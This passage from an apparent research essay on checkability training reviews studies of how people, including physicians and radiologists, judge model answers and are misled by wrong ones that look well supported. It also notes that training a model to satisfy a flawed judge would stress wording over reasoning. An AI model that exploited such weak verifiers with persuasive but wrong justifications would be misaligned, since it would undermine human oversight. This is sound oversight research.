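
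| Reader | If clear steps help everyone | If detail becomes redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Can't solve the problem | More accurate | More accurate |
| Can solve it but has little time | Faster and more accurate | Slower, and possibly less accurate |
| Can solve it and has plenty of time | Little change in accuracy | Slower, with little change in accuracy |

Most of OpenAI's contractors presumably belong in the middle row. Their improvement from round to round is weaker evidence than it seems that clear steps help everyone. Solutions from the early rounds may have been confusing as well as less detailed, and the final ones were no easier to judge than the starting model's. Reading a justification also didn't help undergraduates who could already judge most competition answers without one.

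Opposite effects on different groups can also cancel out in an average. Kirchner and colleagues found no overall change in contractors' accuracy from what it was on the starting model's solutions. They would have found the same if checkability training had made weaker contractors 6 points more accurate and an equal number of stronger ones 6 points less accurate.

They could look for this in their existing data. If they split the contractors into a stronger and a weaker half, each half would have made roughly 900 judgements on each set of solutions. Chance alone would rarely make the two halves' changes differ by more than about 5 points, so opposite shifts of 6 points would be easy to see. They would have to sort the contractors by accuracy on other sets of solutions, because otherwise a lucky score could both put someone in the stronger half and distort the comparison.

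However, this would mix up skill and speed, since a contractor could be inaccurate for lack of either. A new experiment could separate them by first testing whether each person can solve such problems, then giving some people 45 seconds per solution and others several minutes. It would also need harder problems, because few adults would fail a test of grade-school arithmetic.

### Specialists checking medical answers

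Recent medical studies show how specialists respond to a model's answer in their own field. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians who treat skin conditions, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw a model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could change their own.

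The participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. No group reconsidered the questions without the model's help, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about them again.

The passages seem to have strongly influenced whether physicians changed their minds. The table covers only cases in which either the physician or the model, but not both, was right at first.

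| | At least one passage seemed to support the model | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician gave up the correct answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When a passage seemed supportive, physicians switched to a wrong answer almost as readily as to a right one. In 15 of 23 cases, they gave up a correct answer they had already worked out. A small verifier is assumed to lack the protection of having worked out the answer first. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which passages seemed supportive. Physicians may have found a passage convincing partly because they were already unsure of their answer.

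The physicians had no time limit, but the researchers expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes. That is less than two minutes per question, including reading the passages, so some physicians may also have hurried.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that compared radiologists with different levels of experience. The 27 radiologists classified 50 breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong.

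| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, and experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong. A test with few wrong outputs could therefore make experts and novices look equally good at checking. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions came without reasoning, so this experiment can't show whether a written justification would have helped the radiologists or misled them further.

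Specialists may also gain less from a model's correct answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. This result is weaker than expertise reversal, because the lists did not make the specialists less accurate.

If the eventual checkers are experts, a model judge may also look for the wrong faults. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared physicians with two versions of a model judge on the same 100 machine-written messages to patients. The physicians reported 54 errors of clinical reasoning, while the model judges reported 43 and 36. For communication and readability, the physicians reported 16 errors and the model judges 37 and 32. These counts don't show who was right. But if the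 physicians were closer to the truth, training a model to satisfy either judge would put too much emphasis on wording and too little on reasoning.
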